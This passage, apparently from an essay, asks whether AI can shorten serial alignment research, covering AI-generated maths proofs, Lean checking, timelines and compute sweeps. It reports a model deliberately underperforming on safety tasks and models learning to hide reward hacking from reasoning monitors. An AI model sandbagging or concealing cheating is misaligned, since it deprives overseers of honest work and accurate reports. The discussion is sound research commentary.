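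Much of this took little computation. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they say rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. (One of the biggest results, which restricted where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, came from a separate procedure and probably took far more.) The gain on a typical problem therefore came mainly from the quality and speed of a model's reasoning.

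Some of the results also depended on one another. One paper settles whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two other new theorems in the same release. People might have taken years to get from one result to the next.

However, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on the 9 percent that the model solved. Researchers wouldn't have that advantage if alignment depended on a chain of five particular insights, because they couldn't swap the harder ones for easier ones. If each insight had a 9 percent chance of success, independent of the others, all five would succeed about six times in a million. At the 32 percent that djbinder found for the most-discussed problems, all five would succeed about one time in 300. Better models and repeated attempts would raise these chances a lot, so the figures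 show only that a high count of solved problems doesn't imply a high chance of solving the ones you need.

### Proofs have a checker

Mathematicians can also check what the machines produce. The AI's explanation of the Riemann proof is more than 250,000 pages long and would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), some experts were already sure of the proof two days after the announcement, because they had double-checked its certificate in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof.

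Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, so somebody has to read the statement. Leech and colleagues note that the statement for OpenAI's zeta function result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Nobody has written a comparably short formal definition of an honest model.

Finding the right definitions may be most of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a theorem of his own that was straightforward to state exactly. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. For a famous open problem, much of that work is already done. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* goes further by including open problems that its designers chose so that a program could check any proposed solution. The mathematics record is thus strong evidence about questions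 already posed precisely, but weaker evidence about finding the question.

Cotton-Barratt thinks conceptual alignment research is harder to automate than experiments because there is no verifiable signal of progress. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that some checks may be unsafe. A capability researcher can train a model and see whether it does better, but testing a theory of superintelligence alignment this way would require building a superintelligence and seeing what it did.

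Slow checking cancels much of the benefit of faster thinking. Suppose a chain of ten insights takes 25 years of human thinking, and people need two months to check each insight before anyone builds on it. Without AI, the chain takes 300 months of thinking and 20 of checking. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast cuts the thinking to six months but leaves the checking at 20, so the work goes about 12 times as fast instead of 50. Skipping the checks would save 20 months, but a mistake in the second insight could then ruin the eight that follow.

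The judges may also have to consider whether the AI is holding back. OpenAI, as frmsaul notes, caught its GPT-6 Astra model deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. Researchers have some chance of noticing this when the work is scored, but to notice it in a philosophical argument, they would have to know how good an argument the model could have written.

Carlsmith thinks experiments can improve the judging itself. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in conceptual arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people catch them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could practise on futurism by asking a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends.

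With a large compute budget, a team could run many of these experiments at once, testing 50 kinds of assistance on 1,000 flawed arguments in one round, with AI models replacing most of the human judges. The results would depend on how closely the planted mistakes resemble those AI systems make naturally, and Carlsmith admits the answers are harder to establish in philosophy than in physics. Even so, this is probably the most direct way for parallel compute to shorten a chain of conceptual work. If better assistance cut the judging in the ten-insight example from two months to two weeks per insight, the total would fall from 26 months to about 11.

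### How much time is left

Forecasts of when AI could take over this work differ by more than 20 years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which they take to mean that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They published in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

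Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in the same year. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, complains that the report never defines the term.

At the other end, Lee cites a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median date for AGI is 2050. The panel defines AGI as an AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. This is a different milestone from a superhuman AI researcher, but that hardly explains a gap of 23 years. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found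 that superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting world events) underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. That favours the earlier dates, though 18 months is a short record.

Even 2050 is 24 years away, which is a year shorter than one of Soares's long chunks. The 25-year figure is made up, but Soares called it optimistic. If the chain of insights takes anywhere near that long, people working at human speed won't finish it before any of these dates, so the outcome depends on whether AI can shorten the steps before AI becomes dangerous.

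Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best people, so somebody will probably have an AI that good at alignment research for at least a while before any AI can escape. During a 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes, an AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person would do about 12 years of thinking. But if people needed two months to judge each insight, they would get through only one. Outside such a wait, the same AI would also speed up capability research, so it would shorten both the time needed for the sequence of insights and the time left to complete it.

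Some of Soares's critics would rather plan for the case in which he is wrong, because if the chain of insights is too long to complete in time, nothing anyone does will help. They overlook the option of making more time. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a pause is most valuable to someone who thinks the remaining work is serial.

### A result that changes the question

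One finding on Carlsmith's list of empirical work shows how a result can make researchers drop the question they started with. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that is about to cheat on a task sometimes writes that it will. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising such passages in training, an obvious remedy, hides the reward hacking without removing it.

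Suppose a team with 1,000 GPUs hasn't heard of this result and wants to know how strong to make the penalty. It chooses 20 strengths, ten learning rates and five sets of instructions for the grader, and launches all 1,000 combinations at once. Each run takes two days. Another model then reads the trained models' reasoning and counts how often it mentions cheating. The rate was 40 percent before training and is 1 percent in the best run. By the score the team chose, the sweep has worked, and the natural next step is a finer sweep around the best settings.

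One researcher has also kept a set of tests that catch the cheating itself, and finds that the winning model still cheats 35 percent of the time. The strength of the penalty no longer matters much. The team now needs to know whether the written reasoning has anything to do with what the model does. The team might test this by editing the reasoning halfway through a task and seeing whether the model's actions change.

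No run in the sweep includes the new test, and a million more combinations of penalty, learning rate and instructions wouldn't have included it either. The sweep's compute was still useful, because the team can run the test on all 1,000 saved models in an afternoon and learn at what penalty strength the reasoning stopped mattering. But the team couldn't have put the test in its original plan without already suspecting that models would learn to hide their intentions.

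If asked for every way the sweep could mislead, a team of AI agents might have listed 300, including this one. The team could then have run the extra tests, or at least those it took seriously, before knowing which were needed. Now that Baker and colleagues have published, any team can include in its first round a test that previously had to wait for their discovery.

The sweep took two days on 1,000 GPUs and would have taken five and a half years on one. The extra GPUs didn't shorten the time it took to discover that the team was asking the wrong question, which depended on how long the researcher needed to look at the other tests. If nobody had kept those tests, the team would have gone on tuning the penalty.
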